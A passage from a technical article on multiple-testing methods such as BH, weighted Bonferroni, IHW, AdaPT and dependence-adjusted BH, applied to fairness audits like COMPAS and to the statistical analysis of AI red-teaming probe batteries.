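Both proofs assume that the auditor knows the target in advance. In the COMPAS audit the target was the overall false positive rate, which Cherian and Candès had to estimate from the same data, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover their main example. Estimating the target can also create negative dependence. For example, if two equally large groups make up the whole population, one group's estimated disparity is exactly minus the other's. They expect BH to work anyway, and tested this on census data from California with a model that predicts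 income. They audited 89 groups 1,000 times at each of several sample sizes. The FDR never rose above 4.5%, against a limit of 10%, and it was at most 0.5% in the two tasks with an estimated target. That is reassuring about false flags, but a method that flagged nothing would also have an FDR of zero, and they report no power for this experiment.

Overlap can also make the FDR count one problem several times. Suppose an auditor correctly flags nine overlapping groups because they all contain the same badly treated people. A tenth, false flag would make up only 10% of the list, even though the nine correct flags amount to a single finding. The three groups flagged for low predictive value are nested, so the problem may be mostly among white women under 25.

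Even with a known target and a 0-or-1 measure, the FDR guarantee holds only in the limit as the dataset grows. The p-values rely on a normal approximation and an estimated standard error, and both can fail badly in small groups. For example, if a group has three non-reoffenders, all rated high-risk, every resample that includes any of them gives a rate of 100%. The bootstrap estimate of uncertainty is then almost zero, and so is the p-value. But if the group's true rate were 35%, exactly at the limit, all three would be rated high-risk 4.3% of the time. An auditor who splits people by race, sex and age at once will get groups this small, and should set a minimum size or use an exact test.

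### Empirical likelihood instead of the bootstrap

Two papers from 2026 replace the bootstrap with empirical likelihood. The auditor reweights the observations so that the group's disparity equals the tolerance, keeping the weights as close to uniform as possible. If the weights have to become very uneven, the data conflict with the null hypothesis. The test statistic measures this unevenness and is zero when the observed disparity is within tolerance. For a group exactly at tolerance in a large sample, the statistic is zero half the time and follows a chi-square distribution otherwise, so the auditor can compute a p-value without resampling.

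Tang, Xie and colleagues apply BH to these p-values in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (early 2026). They say that BH controls the "false flagging rate", another name for the FDR. Their proof covers only groups that don't overlap, so it is narrower than the bootstrap result.

They tested the flagging method on two groups, with 2,000 replications and a level of 5%. The highest false flagging rate was 1.6%, when one group was exactly at the tolerance and the other was 0.10 above it. In that setting, the method caught the failing group 48% of the time. This was an easy test, because BH should hold the rate to 2.5% when one of the two groups is within tolerance. In ten of the 16 settings, both groups exceeded the tolerance, so a false flag was impossible.

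The method did better on confidence regions. Regions meant to cover the true disparities 95% of the time did so in 94% to 95% of simulations with at least 2,000 observations, compared with 89% to 93% for the bootstrap. A simplified version took about two seconds for a simulation that took the bootstrap 50 minutes.

A more basic problem with Tang and colleagues' certification procedure is that it issues a certificate of fairness when the data fail to reject the null hypothesis that every disparity is zero. This treats "not flagged" as "safe", so a developer could make a certificate more likely by supplying less data. Cherian and Candès's auditor, by contrast, has to find positive evidence before certifying anything.

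### Trading false flags for sensitivity

Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, separate two uses of a flag: formal findings against a developer, which need protection against false flags, and early warnings, which should miss as few violations as possible. For formal findings, which they call "violation certification", they use a constrained test similar to the one above. This is still flagging in the sense used here, because the auditor proves that a group exceeds the tolerance. For early warnings, they offer a split test and a more sensitive adjusted version.

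They compared these tests with an ordinary t-test in simulations with 1,000 observations, 26 disjoint groups, a known target and 100 replications. Each group had about 38 observations, the tolerance was 0.25, and BH ran at 5%. These are the results for normally distributed data:

| Test, followed by BH | False flagging rate, all groups at zero disparity | False flagging rate, all groups at tolerance | Power, all groups 0.25 above tolerance | Power, all groups 0.50 above tolerance |
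|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 0% | 5% | 29% | 91% |
| t-test | 0% | 3% | 25% | 90% |
| Split | 23% | 27% | 32% | 89% |
| Adjusted split | 30% | 90% | 59% | 95% |

When half the groups were at tolerance and half were 0.25 above it, the adjusted split test had 58% power and a false flagging rate of 15.5%. The constrained test had 19% power and a false flagging rate of 4.4%. With valid p-values, BH would have kept the false flagging rate to about 2.5%, so the constrained test's p-values may be slightly too small, though 100 replications are too few to tell. The constrained test outperformed the t-test most clearly on skewed data. With half the groups 0.10 above tolerance, the constrained test had 47% power and the t-test had 13%, and both kept the false flagging rate below 5%.

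The warning tests gain sensitivity by dividing each group at random into two halves and including in the test statistic a measure of how much the halves differ. That difference is unrelated to whether the model treats the group badly, yet this part of the statistic alone is designed to flag 5% of groups, however fair the model is. In large samples, according to Tang and colleagues' formulas, the adjusted test has a 12.6% chance of flagging a group exactly at tolerance and a 74% chance of flagging one two standard errors above it. The constrained test run at a level of 12.6% would catch 80% of groups two standard errors above tolerance and flag hardly any that are well within it. An auditor who wants more warnings would do better to raise the level of an ordinary test.

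The 23% in the table, for groups with no disparity, probably has another cause. BH's first threshold for 26 groups is 0.0019, and the split test has only about 19 pairs of observations per group. An approximate p-value can be accurate near 0.05 but much too small when it is far below 0.05, which is the range BH and Bonferroni use.

On COMPAS, Tang and colleagues use the constrained test to report, with 90% confidence, that the positive predictive value is at least 2.51 percentage points higher for African-American than for white defendants. Cherian and Candès's bootstrap gives a lower bound of 1.87 points at the same confidence level. But the theory behind the constrained test's bound requires the error in the target to be negligible. Here the target is the positive predictive value for white defendants, which is estimated from the same dataset, so some of the improvement probably comes from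 ignoring that error.

### What carries over to red teaming

A red team can adapt this audit by replacing groups with probes and the performance measure with the harmful rate, and by fixing the tolerance in advance. Because the target is then known and each score is 0 or 1, the red team can use the exact binomial test, which gives valid p-values without the bootstrap or a large sample.

The result on overlapping groups also applies to probes that all use the same score. For example, a team could score each response once as harmful or not, and test every combination of language, topic and style of attack. A Spanish role-play prompt about weapons would count towards several tests and push their results in the same direction. The argument fails when probes share prompts but have different scoring rules, because a response can then count as harmful for one probe and harmless for another.

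A fairness audit usually compares each group with the average, so a model that treats every group equally badly would pass. For most safety failures, a red team needs to compare each group's failure rate with a fixed limit instead. A model that gives usable weapons instructions at the same rate in every language has a serious problem, even though there is no disparity between languages.

The biggest practical difference between a fairness audit and red teaming is the supply of data. A red team can write more prompts for any probe, but an auditor of COMPAS can't create more defendants, so tests on the smallest groups will always have the least power. In the eight-probe example, Bonferroni caught a probe with a true harmful rate of 4% in only 18% of evaluations with 200 prompts per probe, but would catch it in about 69% with 600 independent prompts. The team has to fix the number of prompts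 in advance, however, because adding prompts until a result becomes significant makes ordinary p-values invalid.

New prompts also help when the list of groups isn't fixed in advance. Cherian and Candès suggest that an auditor with an unlimited number of possible groups should split the data, search one part for suspicious groups and test those groups on the other. Splitting leaves less data for each step, which reduces statistical power. A red team can instead search all its existing data and write new prompts for the test.

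## Giving some probes more weight: covariate-weighted testing

Bonferroni and BH treat all the probes in a battery alike, even though an evaluator often has some idea where a model is likely to fail. For example, the previous version of the model may have failed certain probes, or one category of attack may have worked on every similar model. Statisticians call such information a covariate, meaning anything known about a probe, other than its p-value, that helps predict whether the probe will find a failure.

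The simplest way to use a covariate is to turn it into weights. The evaluator gives each probe a weight of zero or more, makes the weights average 1, and divides each p-value by its probe's weight. The evaluator then applies Bonferroni or BH to the weighted p-values. A weight of 2 has the same effect as doubling the probe's threshold.

Suppose the previous version of the model failed probes A, C, E and F, on different prompts from the ones used now. The evaluator gives these four a weight of 1.5 and the others 0.5. The last column of the table shows the results if the evaluator had guessed wrong and reversed the weights.

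| Probe | p-value | Weight | Weighted p-value | Weighted p-value, weights reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00006 | 1.5 | 0.00004 | 0.00012 |
| B | 0.00079 | 0.5 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |
| C | 0.0025 | 1.5 | 0.0017 | 0.0050 |
| D | 0.0075 | 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.0050 |
| E | 0.020 | 1.5 | 0.013 | 0.040 |
| F | 0.049 | 1.5 | 0.033 | 0.098 |
| G | 0.37 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| H | 0.57 | 0.5 | 1.14 | 0.38 |
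| Probes flagged by BH | 5 | | 6 | 4 |

With the original weights, F has the sixth-smallest weighted p-value, 0.033, which is below BH's sixth threshold of 0.0375, so BH flags A to F. With the weights reversed, E's weighted p-value of 0.040 is above the fifth threshold of 0.0313, and BH flags only A to D.

The results differ under weighted Bonferroni, where the thresholds are 0.0094 for a weight of 1.5 and 0.0031 for a weight of 0.5. The original weights produce the same three flags as before, A to C, and the reversed weights add D. The lower weight doesn't make a probe harder to flag here, because a probe with a weight of 0.5 needs eleven harmful responses, the same as without weights, while a probe with a weight of 1.5 needs only ten. The chance of at least one false flag in the battery is at most 4.0%, so the weights use some of the 5% that the unweighted version left unused.

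### Why poor weights cost power but not error control

Under weighted Bonferroni, a probe within tolerance that has weight w has at most a wα/m chance of a false flag. By the union bound, the FWER is at most α/m times the total weight of the probes within tolerance. The weights of all the probes sum to m, so the FWER cannot exceed α, whichever probes the evaluator favours.

The proof for BH changes just as little. Each true null contributes at most wα/m to the FDR instead of α/m, and these contributions still sum to at most α. If F, G and H were the only probes within tolerance, the FDR limit would be 1.6% with the original weights and 2.2% with the reversed ones, compared with 1.9% for ordinary BH. Ignatiadis and Huber (2017), in *Covariate powered cross-weighted multiple testing with false discovery rate control*, credit this result to Genovese and colleagues, who showed in 2006 that weighted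 BH controls the FDR under the same assumptions as BH if the analyst sets the weights without looking at the p-values.

Choosing the weights after seeing the p-values can invalidate the error-rate guarantee. An evaluator who puts the entire weight of 8 on the probe with the smallest p-value will flag that probe whenever its p-value is at or below 0.05. If all eight probes are independent and exactly at tolerance, the evaluator will raise a false flag in about a third of evaluations.

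Poor weights reduce power, though often by less than one might expect. In a battery of a hundred probes, consider a failing probe that unweighted Bonferroni would catch half the time. If the test statistic is roughly normal, doubling the probe's weight raises that chance to 58%, halving it lowers the chance to 42%, and a weight of 0.1 lowers it to 27%. Ignatiadis and Huber say that bad weights decrease power only slightly, which is fair for moderate weights. But a probe with a weight of zero will practically never be flagged, however often the model fails it, so a minimum weight would be sensible in a safety evaluation.

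Giving a few probes much more weight takes relatively little away from the rest. If ten probes in a hundred get a weight of 4, the other ninety still have 0.67 each. In the same example, the chance of catching a failure would be 66% for a favoured probe and 46% for any other. *Using eQTL weights to improve power for genome-wide association studies*, a study of childhood asthma, shows the same pattern among 300,821 genetic variants. The researchers gave more weight to the 10.6% that a database linked to gene activity, and the other variants fell only slightly in the ranking.

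### Learning the weights from the same data

Evaluators may know that a covariate matters without knowing how much weight it deserves. Independent Hypothesis Weighting (IHW), which Ignatiadis, Huber and colleagues introduced in 2016, estimates the weights from the p-values under test. It avoids the problem of looking first by never using a p-value to set its own weight:

1. Split the hypotheses into groups called folds, so that the p-values in one fold are independent of those in the others.
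2. Put one fold aside. In the remaining folds, estimate how common small p-values are at each level of the covariate.
3. Find the threshold for each level that would give the most rejections while keeping the estimated FDR within the limit.
4. Turn these thresholds into weights for the fold that was put aside, scaled so that they average 1.
5. Repeat this for every fold, then pool all the hypotheses and run weighted BH once.

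If a probe that is within tolerance gets a small p-value by chance, that p-value can raise the weights of similar probes in other folds, but not the probe's own weight. When the covariate is uninformative, the software pushes the weights towards 1, so the result is close to ordinary BH.

Ignatiadis and Huber's main example has about 16 billion hypotheses. In cells from 75 people, they looked for links between small DNA differences and a chemical mark of gene activity elsewhere on the same chromosome. The covariate was the distance between the two locations, because links between nearby locations are more plausible. They used only chromosomes 1 and 2, treated each as a fold, and limited the FDR to 1% with the BY correction for dependence. The learned weights were zero for pairs that were very far apart, and they more than doubled the number of discoveries.

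Bioconductor's *Introduction to IHW*, the guide to the method's software, compares gene activity in an airway dataset, using each gene's average activity as the covariate. At an FDR of 10%, BH made 4,099 discoveries and IHW made 4,896, an increase of 19%. The software divided the genes into 22 levels of activity and gave the lowest ten a weight of zero. A biologist may accept that, since genes with such low activity rarely give a clear result, but a red team would lose any chance of a discovery from a large part of its test battery.

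The strength of the guarantee depends on which correction is applied after weighting. Weighted Bonferroni is valid if the folds are independent of one another. Each probe's weight then comes from data independent of its own p-value, so the union bound still holds, even if probes within a fold depend on one another. Ignatiadis and Huber prove that the weighted BY procedure is valid under the same condition.

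BH is harder, because the proof of its guarantee sets one probe's p-value to zero and assumes that nothing else changes. Under IHW, changing that p-value would alter the weights in other folds. Ignatiadis and Huber therefore offer a modified version, IHWc. It treats every p-value at or below some cutoff as zero while learning the weights, and it never rejects a hypothesis whose p-value is above that cutoff. Replacing a rejected probe's p-value with zero then leaves all the weights unchanged. They prove that IHWc controls the FDR when all the hypotheses are independent. For ordinary IHW with BH, the evidence is simulations and a result for very large numbers of tests.

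### AdaPT: hiding part of each p-value

Adaptive p-value thresholding (AdaPT), which Lihua Lei and William Fithian published in 2018, protects against overfitting by hiding information from the analyst. Chao and Fithian (2021), in *AdaPT-GMM*, describe how it works:

1. The analyst sees every covariate, but only the smaller of p and 1 − p for each hypothesis. A p-value of 0.01 looks the same as one of 0.99.
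2. The analyst proposes a threshold for each value of the covariate. The software counts R, the number of p-values at or below their thresholds, and A, the number equally close to 1.
3. A true null is at least as likely to produce a p-value near 1 as one near 0, so A serves as an estimate of the number of false rejections. The estimated FDP is (1 + A)/R.
4. If this estimate is within the limit, AdaPT rejects the R hypotheses. Otherwise the analyst lowers some thresholds, sees the full p-values that are no longer in either region, and tries again.

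The analyst can use any model, or intuition, to choose the next thresholds. The FDR guarantee still holds if the null p-values are independent and meet the condition in step 3.

However, AdaPT is a poor fit for most safety batteries. Its estimate of the false discovery proportion is always at least 1/R, where R is the number of rejections, so at an FDR of 5% it must reject either at least 20 hypotheses or none. It could not flag anything in the eight-probe battery, even if every response were harmful.

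Probes that a model passes easily cause more trouble. Suppose a battery has a hundred probes with 200 prompts each. The model fails 20 of them badly and has a harmful rate of 1% on the other 80, against a tolerance of 2%. About 32 of the clean probes will have p-values above 0.95. With a threshold of 0.05, AdaPT would estimate that (1 + 32)/20, or 165%, of the flags are false, when almost none are. Lower thresholds don't solve this, because about 11 clean probes will have no harmful responses at all and p-values of exactly 1. AdaPT would flag nothing. (Exact p-values from counts can also violate the condition in step 3, unless the evaluator smooths them with a random adjustment.)

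AdaPT-GMM, Chao and Fithian's newer version of AdaPT, changes the range of p-values used for comparison. In one of their settings, it compares p-values below 0.2 with those between 0.3 and 0.9, a range three times as wide. It no longer counts p-values above 0.9, which would exclude about 54 of the 80 clean probes in the example. The minimum number of rejections at an FDR of 5% also falls from 20 to seven. AdaPT-GMM adds a model that predicts the size of each effect from the covariates, and errors in that model can reduce power but not break the guarantee.

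The new setting also limits a form of abuse. Chao and Fithian point out that in the original AdaPT, a motivated analyst could hold the threshold for one favourite hypothesis at 0.5 throughout, giving it nearly a 50% chance of rejection even if it were a true null. In the newer version with this setting, a hypothesis with a p-value above 0.2 can never be rejected.

### Covariates and the family-wise error rate

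Most work on covariates aims to control the FDR, but an evaluator whose flags block releases needs FWER control. In *Covariate Adaptive Family-wise Error Rate Control for Genome-Wide Association Studies*, Zhou, Zhang and Chen (2020) use the covariates to estimate how likely each null hypothesis is to be true. They then apply a form of weighted Bonferroni, choosing the thresholds that maximise the expected number of correct rejections while keeping the expected number of false ones at or below α.

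They tested the method on 27 human traits, with about nine million genetic variants and 75 covariates, and found more significant regions than the competing methods for 21 of the traits. Their proof holds only in the limit as the number of tests grows, and it assumes that the pairs of p-values and covariates are independent across hypotheses. For fifty probes, weighted Bonferroni with weights fixed beforehand gives an exact guarantee and doesn't require independence.

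### What independent comparisons found

Developers of these methods usually report large gains. In *Fast and covariate-adaptive method amplifies detection power in large-scale multiple hypothesis testing*, Zhang, Xia and Zou (2019) found 32% more genetic associations with their own method, AdaFDR, than with BH.

Independent testing found smaller, generally modest gains in power. In *A practical guide to methods controlling false discoveries in computational biology*, Korthauer, Kimes and colleagues (2019) compared BH and Storey's method with six newer ones, five of which use covariates. They ran each simulation setting 100 times and added six case studies with real data. The gains grew with the number of tests, the share of real effects and the quality of the covariate.

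For red teaming, the number of tests matters most. IHW had no visible advantage over BH until there were at least several thousand tests, and AdaPT had low power with fewer than 1,000. AdaPT also rejected fewer hypotheses than the classic methods in about a quarter of the case-study datasets. IHW was less powerful than the classic methods in about 10% of simulation settings, usually by a small margin. Adding a completely uninformative covariate did little harm to most methods.

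Some methods gained power by exceeding the FDR limit. One, which estimates a separate local error rate for each group of hypotheses, exceeded it substantially with 10,000 or fewer tests. Another, FDR regression, exceeded it in more than 40% of simulation settings, often because the test statistics were not normally distributed, as the method assumes.

Chao and Fithian later repeated the benchmark with AdaPT-GMM included. They report large gains where AdaPT had failed and consistent gains over the other methods, but they were testing their own method.

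A red team with tens or hundreds of probes therefore has little reason to learn weights from those same probes. Fixed weights based on earlier evidence suit the team better, and Ignatiadis and Huber recommend them when an analyst expects only a handful of discoveries. All these comparisons used simulations or biological data, so they are only a rough guide to how much weighting would help with safety probes.

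### Which covariates are valid for probes

A covariate adds power only if it helps predict failures. The usual condition for controlling the error rate is that the covariate and the p-value are independent when the null hypothesis is true. Chao and Fithian give a form of this condition that suits safety tests better. They require that any assumption made about the p-values still holds once the covariate is known. For fixed weights, this means that the p-values must be valid at every value of the covariate.

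The difference matters because probes within tolerance can have different harmful rates. A model might have a rate of 0.1% on weapons probes and 1.9% on insult probes. Attack category then predicts the p-values of probes within tolerance, so strict independence fails. But the exact test is valid at both rates, and weights based on category are safe if the evaluator fixes them in advance.

Learning such weights with IHW is harder. Bioconductor adds the criterion that a covariate used to learn weights should not drive the correlation between tests. For example, a variant's position on the genome is an invalid covariate in studies that link variants to disease, because neighbouring variants are correlated. Attack categories can have the same problem if all the role-play probes share templates. The evaluator would have to keep probes with a common template in the same fold, and if the whole category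 shares one template, the other folds have no data for learning its weight.

The number of prompts is another natural covariate, since larger probes have more power. It is valid if the p-values come from an exact test, but not if they come from a poor approximation. For example, four harmful responses out of 50, at a tolerance of 2%, have an exact p-value of 0.018, but the normal approximation gives 0.0012. If the approximation were used, weights that favoured small probes would favour those whose p-values are wrong. Korthauer and colleagues found a similar problem in one case study. Gene set size was informative, but with one type of test it was related to the p-values even under the null hypothesis, so they left that analysis out of their main results.

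### Using an earlier model's failures

An earlier model's results are probably the most useful covariate available to a red team. Researchers in genetics already use earlier studies in this way, and Zhang and Chen (2019), in *Covariate Adaptive False Discovery Rate Control with Applications to Omics-Wide Multiple Testing*, prove that their method controls the FDR for any number of independent tests if its settings come from independent data. (Earlier results can also enter through a conditional false discovery rate instead of weights.)

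However, the evaluator must compute the weights and the p-values from different prompts. If a probe's 200 prompts happen to include unusually many that provoke harmful responses, both the earlier model and the new one will tend to do badly on them. The earlier model's failures raise the probe's weight, and the same sample gives the new model a small p-value, even if its true harmful rate is within tolerance.

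In the worst case, this is as bad as choosing the weights after seeing the results. Suppose both models fail on exactly the same prompts, and all eight probes are exactly at tolerance. An evaluator who puts all the weight on the probe with the most earlier failures has also picked the one with the smallest current p-value. The chance of a false flag is then 33%. With fresh prompts it is 4.9%, because the earlier results don't predict which probes will have more failures by chance in the new sample.

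*E-values as unnormalized weights in multiple testing* (2022) uses data without this problem. The p-values for 24,906 genes came from one measurement technology and the side information came from another, and the two experiments used different mice. With this side information, IHW made 2,016 discoveries, and a weighted method with Storey's adjustment made 2,274.

New prompts built from the same twenty templates are enough if the probe is meant to cover only those templates. If the evaluator instead regards the templates as a sample of the ways people might attack the model, new templates are needed too, because an unlucky set would affect both rounds. The developer may also have trained the new model on the old failures. The weights would still be valid, but they could be useless or even misleading, because the new model may do best on the probes that the old one failed.

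Evaluators without an earlier model could set the weights from a pilot round, but Hasan and Schliekelman (2017), in *Optimal Covariate Weighting Increases Discoveries in High-throughput Biology*, report that splitting a dataset this way loses more power than the weights recover. A team with 200 prompts per probe would usually do better to use them all in an unweighted test.

When a team has to reuse prompts, it could calculate each p-value conditionally on the earlier results. Ignatiadis and Huber note that any covariate is allowed in principle if the p-values take it into account. A red team would then need a statistical model of how likely the new AI model is to fail each prompt given the old model's results, which is much harder to justify than a binomial test.

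### Likely failures and severe failures

So far the weights have reflected how likely a probe is to find a failure. An evaluator may instead want to give more weight to probes for the most harmful failures. This is the older use of weights. According to *Tests for differential gene expression using weights in oligonucleotide microarray experiments*, Holm introduced weights into his procedure to express the importance of each hypothesis.

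Both kinds of weight control the error rate, but one can raise a probe's weight where the other lowers it. Suppose B, D, G and H concern weapons, and the other four probes concern milder harms. Severity would then justify the reversed weights in the table. With those weights, BH would flag four probes instead of six, dropping E and F. Weighted Bonferroni would flag D, a weapons probe that has a 5% rate of harmful responses and that the unweighted version missed. Someone worried about weapons might well prefer these weights.

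Multiplying the two sets of weights would make every probe's weight 0.75, which becomes 1 after rescaling. The battery would look unweighted, although the evaluator had made two strong judgements about it. Publishing the two sets separately lets readers disagree with one without rejecting the other.

Evaluators cannot leave this choice to methods that learn weights. IHW maximizes the number of discoveries, so it counts a mild failure the same as a catastrophic one. Ignatiadis and Huber compare a related problem to searching for lost keys under a streetlight. Prioritizing tests with large samples may produce more discoveries, but an analyst can miss larger and possibly more valuable effects in smaller samples.

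A probe for a severe harm, such as weapons, should get more weight when the evaluator is flagging problems but less when certifying safety. A higher weight makes it easier to reject the null hypothesis, which in certification means declaring the probe safe. With eight certificates under Bonferroni at 5%, a probe with no harmful responses needs 252 prompts to pass at a tolerance of 2%. A weight of 0.5 raises this to 286 prompts, and a weight of 1.5 lowers it to 232.

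### Probes that come in groups

Attack categories can also serve as the groups in hierarchical FDR control, which tests whole groups first and individual probes second.

Drug safety offers a precedent. A clinical trial may record dozens of different adverse events, which researchers classify by body system, such as the skin or the digestive tract. In 2004 Devan Mehrotra and Joseph Heyse proposed a "double FDR" method for such data, which uses the fact that a real side effect often appears in several related events. A later version of the method has three steps:

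1. Within each body system, calculate a BH-adjusted p-value for each event, which is the lowest FDR level at which BH would flag it. Take the smallest as the p-value for the whole system.
2. Run BH across the body systems.
3. In each system that passes, flag the events whose adjusted p-values are within the limit.

Suppose that, of the eight probes, A, C, E and F use role play and B, D, G and H use translated prompts. The smallest adjusted p-values are 0.00024 for role play and 0.0032 for translation, so both groups pass at 5%. In the role-play group, BH is applied to only four p-values and flags all four. In the translation group, it flags B and D. The total is six, one more than BH flags without groups.

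Changing the groups can change the result. If A to D form one group and E to H the other, the smallest adjusted p-value in the second group is E's, at 0.08, so that group fails at the first step and the evaluator flags only A to D. As with weights, the evaluator has to fix the groups before seeing the results.

Neither stage of testing by itself limits the FDR of the complete list. A clean group can reach the second stage because one of its p-values was small by luck, and testing that p-value again at the same significance level doesn't account for this selection. In 2014, Benjamini and Marina Bogomolov proposed correcting for it by multiplying the significance level used within groups by the share of groups that passed. If two of 20 groups pass, the evaluator tests their probes at 0.5% instead of 5%. For independent tests, this limits the average FDP across the selected groups, which is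 not the same as the FDR of the complete list. Ignatiadis and Huber mention another approach, by Ruth Heller and colleagues, which replaces the p-values in the selected groups with p-values conditional on the selection.

Grouping works best when failures cluster, and it can miss a failure that occurs alone. Suppose a battery of 100 probes is split into five groups of 20, and one probe has a p-value of 0.004 while the rest of its group shows no sign of failure. Adjusting for the 20 probes in the group raises that p-value to 0.08. At the 5% level, the group doesn't advance past the first step even if every other group does, so the evaluator never flags the probe. Ordinary BH over all 100 probes would flag it if at least seven others had p-values of 0.004 or less.

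## Correlated probes and earlier results: conditional methods

Two unrelated statistical methods with "conditional" in their names could help with a red-team battery. Conditional calibration uses knowledge of how the probes are correlated to set a separate threshold for each one. The conditional false discovery rate uses a second p-value for each probe, such as one from testing an earlier model.

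### Calibrating each probe separately

The proof for BH splits the FDR into one contribution from each true null, equal to that null's average share of the list of rejections. BH is valid if no contribution exceeds α/m. Shared prompts and templates can push a contribution above or below that value. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure guards against the worst case by lowering every threshold. In *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence*, William Fithian and Lihua Lei instead calculate each contribution and adjust that probe's threshold until the contribution is at most α/m.

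A probe's contribution depends on the true harmful rates of all the other probes, which nobody knows. Fithian and Lei remove this dependence by conditioning, which means holding part of the data fixed. Suppose that each probe's result is a z-score, the number of standard errors by which it exceeds tolerance, and that the z-scores are normally distributed with known correlations. To calibrate one probe, the evaluator takes each of the other z-scores and subtracts this probe's z-score times the correlation between the two. The remainders, called S, are independent of this probe's z-score. With S held fixed, this probe's z-score determines all the others, and its distribution under the null hypothesis is known. The contribution is then an integral over one variable that involves no unknown rates.

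Fithian and Lei compare three situations for one-sided tests:

- If the probes are independent, the contribution is exactly α/m.
- If no correlation is negative, the contribution is at most α/m, and usually less. A small p-value for this probe tends to come with small p-values for others, so a false flag makes up a smaller share of a longer list.
- In the worst case, the contribution can reach α/m times the harmonic sum from the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, 2.72 for eight probes.

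With eight probes and α = 5%, α/m is 0.00625 and the worst case is 0.017. If all eight probes were within tolerance, their worst-case contributions would add up to an FDR of 13.6%.

### An example with two probes

Suppose a battery has only two probes, for harassment and incitement, and their z-scores have a known correlation of 0.5. The p-values are 0.03 and 0.062. BH at 5% has thresholds of 0.025 and 0.05, so it flags neither probe. Conditional calibration of the harassment probe works as follows:

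1. The z-scores are 1.88 and 1.54, so S is 1.54 − 0.5 × 1.88, or 0.60.
2. Hold S at 0.60 and consider every value the harassment z-score could have taken. If its p-value were below about 0.018, the incitement result would also be extreme enough for BH to flag both probes, and a false harassment flag would be half the list. If its p-value were between 0.018 and 0.025, BH would flag harassment alone.
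3. The contribution is therefore 0.018/2 + 0.007, or 0.016. The limit, α/m, is 0.025.
4. Raise the harassment threshold until the contribution reaches the limit, which happens at about 0.034.

The harassment p-value of 0.03 is below this new threshold, so the evaluator flags that probe. The same calculation leaves the incitement threshold at 0.05, and the evaluator does not flag the incitement probe.

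### The dependence-adjusted BH procedure

Fithian and Lei's dependence-adjusted BH procedure (dBH) does this for a whole battery of probes. Ordinary BH flags every probe whose BH-adjusted p-value is at most α, whereas dBH gives each probe its own cutoff, which can be above or below α.

The cutoffs depend on one another, because each contribution depends on the length of the final list, which depends on all the cutoffs. dBH therefore starts by estimating that length separately for each probe. It counts the probes BH would flag at a level slightly below α (usually 0.9α), and adds one if the probe in question is not among them. When the dependence is positive, it can use α itself.

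If the final list is shorter than one of these estimates, a false flag would make up a larger share of the list than the calculation allowed. dBH then has to prune the list at random, so it draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each flagged probe. It finds the largest r for which at least r probes have a number no greater than r divided by their estimated list length, and keeps only those probes. Suppose four probes pass their cutoffs, but each had an estimated list length of five. There is a 41% chance that all four stay on the list and a 20% chance that none do.

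A red team would struggle to explain to a developer that it had dropped a weapons flag because of a random number. Fithian and Lei also warn that pruning could remove even a hypothesis with an extremely small p-value, and they prefer procedures that never need it. Under a slightly stronger version of PRDS, dBH never prunes and flags every probe that BH flags. A variant called dBY, which starts from the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, never prunes under any dependence and flags every probe that Benjamini–Yekutieli flags.

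Simulations of these methods used 1,000 hypotheses with ten real effects, just strong enough for BH to find about 30% of them at an FDR of 5%. In one set, the correlation was 0.8 between neighbouring tests and fell with distance. In another, the tests came in blocks of 20 with a correlation of 0.5 within each block. dBH had slightly more power than BH. dBY had much more power than Benjamini–Yekutieli, and a version of dBY that repeats the calculation with its first list as the new estimate came close to BH in power. Pruning never occurred in 1,000 runs of each setting. On data about resistance to 16 HIV drugs, the repeated version of dBH gave almost the same results as BH.

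The main benefit of dBH is therefore its proven guarantee, since it adds few flags. That dBH and ordinary BH gave nearly the same answers in these tests also counts in favour of ordinary BH.

Neither procedure protects a single evaluation from a long list of false findings. *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* gives an example from about 610,000 datasets of simulated and real DNA measurements in which every null hypothesis was true. BH correctly reported nothing in more than 95% of them. But when the measurements were correlated, some of the remaining datasets had false findings for as many as 20% of the features tested. If a red team's probes share a few templates, a long list of flags doesn't prove that the flags are real.

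Computing time should not be a problem for most red teams. The number of steps in a simple implementation of dBH grows with the cube of the number of tests, but Fithian and Lei's shortcuts reduce this greatly when few tests are strongly correlated. In one such case, their fastest versions handled a million hypotheses in a few minutes, and the repeated version handled 100,000 in 20 minutes.

### What an evaluator must know about the dependence

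To calculate the cutoffs, an evaluator has to know how all the results would vary together if a given null hypothesis were true. For normal z-scores, this requires every correlation that involves the probe. An evaluator can tell whether ordinary BH is valid from the signs of the correlations alone, because one-sided tests satisfy PRDS if no correlation is negative. Two-sided tests do not satisfy PRDS if any correlation is nonzero.

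Red teams rarely know these correlations and can estimate them only roughly. If two probes score the same 200 responses, the estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.07 at best, and it is closer to 0.2 if the probes share only twenty templates. The exact guarantee no longer applies once the evaluator uses an estimate. The normal model also fits rare failures poorly.

Sometimes the design of the evaluation creates the dependence, so the evaluator knows it exactly. Fithian and Lei describe a trial that compares several treatments with one control group and records a yes-or-no outcome. A red team could use this design to compare eight jailbreak templates, each tested on 200 new prompts, with one set of 200 plain prompts. The null hypothesis is that a template does not raise the rate of harmful responses. A template with 12 harmful responses has a p-value of 0.036 if the plain prompts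 produce four, but 0.17 if they produce seven. An unusually low count for the plain prompts therefore makes all eight templates look more harmful.

To calibrate one template, the evaluator holds fixed the number of harmful responses for each of the other seven templates, and the combined number for this template and the plain prompts. If the null hypothesis is true, those combined harmful responses are equally likely to have come from any of the 400 prompts. The evaluator can then list every possible split between the template and the plain prompts and calculate the contribution exactly, without a normal approximation. Fithian and Lei describe this case but leave the software for some of their examples to later work.

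An evaluator may know only which probes could be related, for instance because they share templates. Fithian and Lei suggest assuming worst-case dependence within each group of possibly related probes and independence from all other probes. They did not develop the idea, but *Controlling the false discovery rate under a non-parametric graphical dependence model* (2025) addresses this kind of setting.

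The case where each probe can depend on at most one other shows the possible gain. With the p-values of all probes outside the pair fixed, a BH list that includes the probe can have only two lengths, depending on whether it also includes the partner. Each length adds at most α/m to the probe's contribution to the FDR, so the FDR across all m probes is at most 2α. Running BH at 2.5% would then hold the FDR to 5% for a battery of any size. For the same guarantee with a hundred probes, Benjamini–Yekutieli would have to run at 0.96%.

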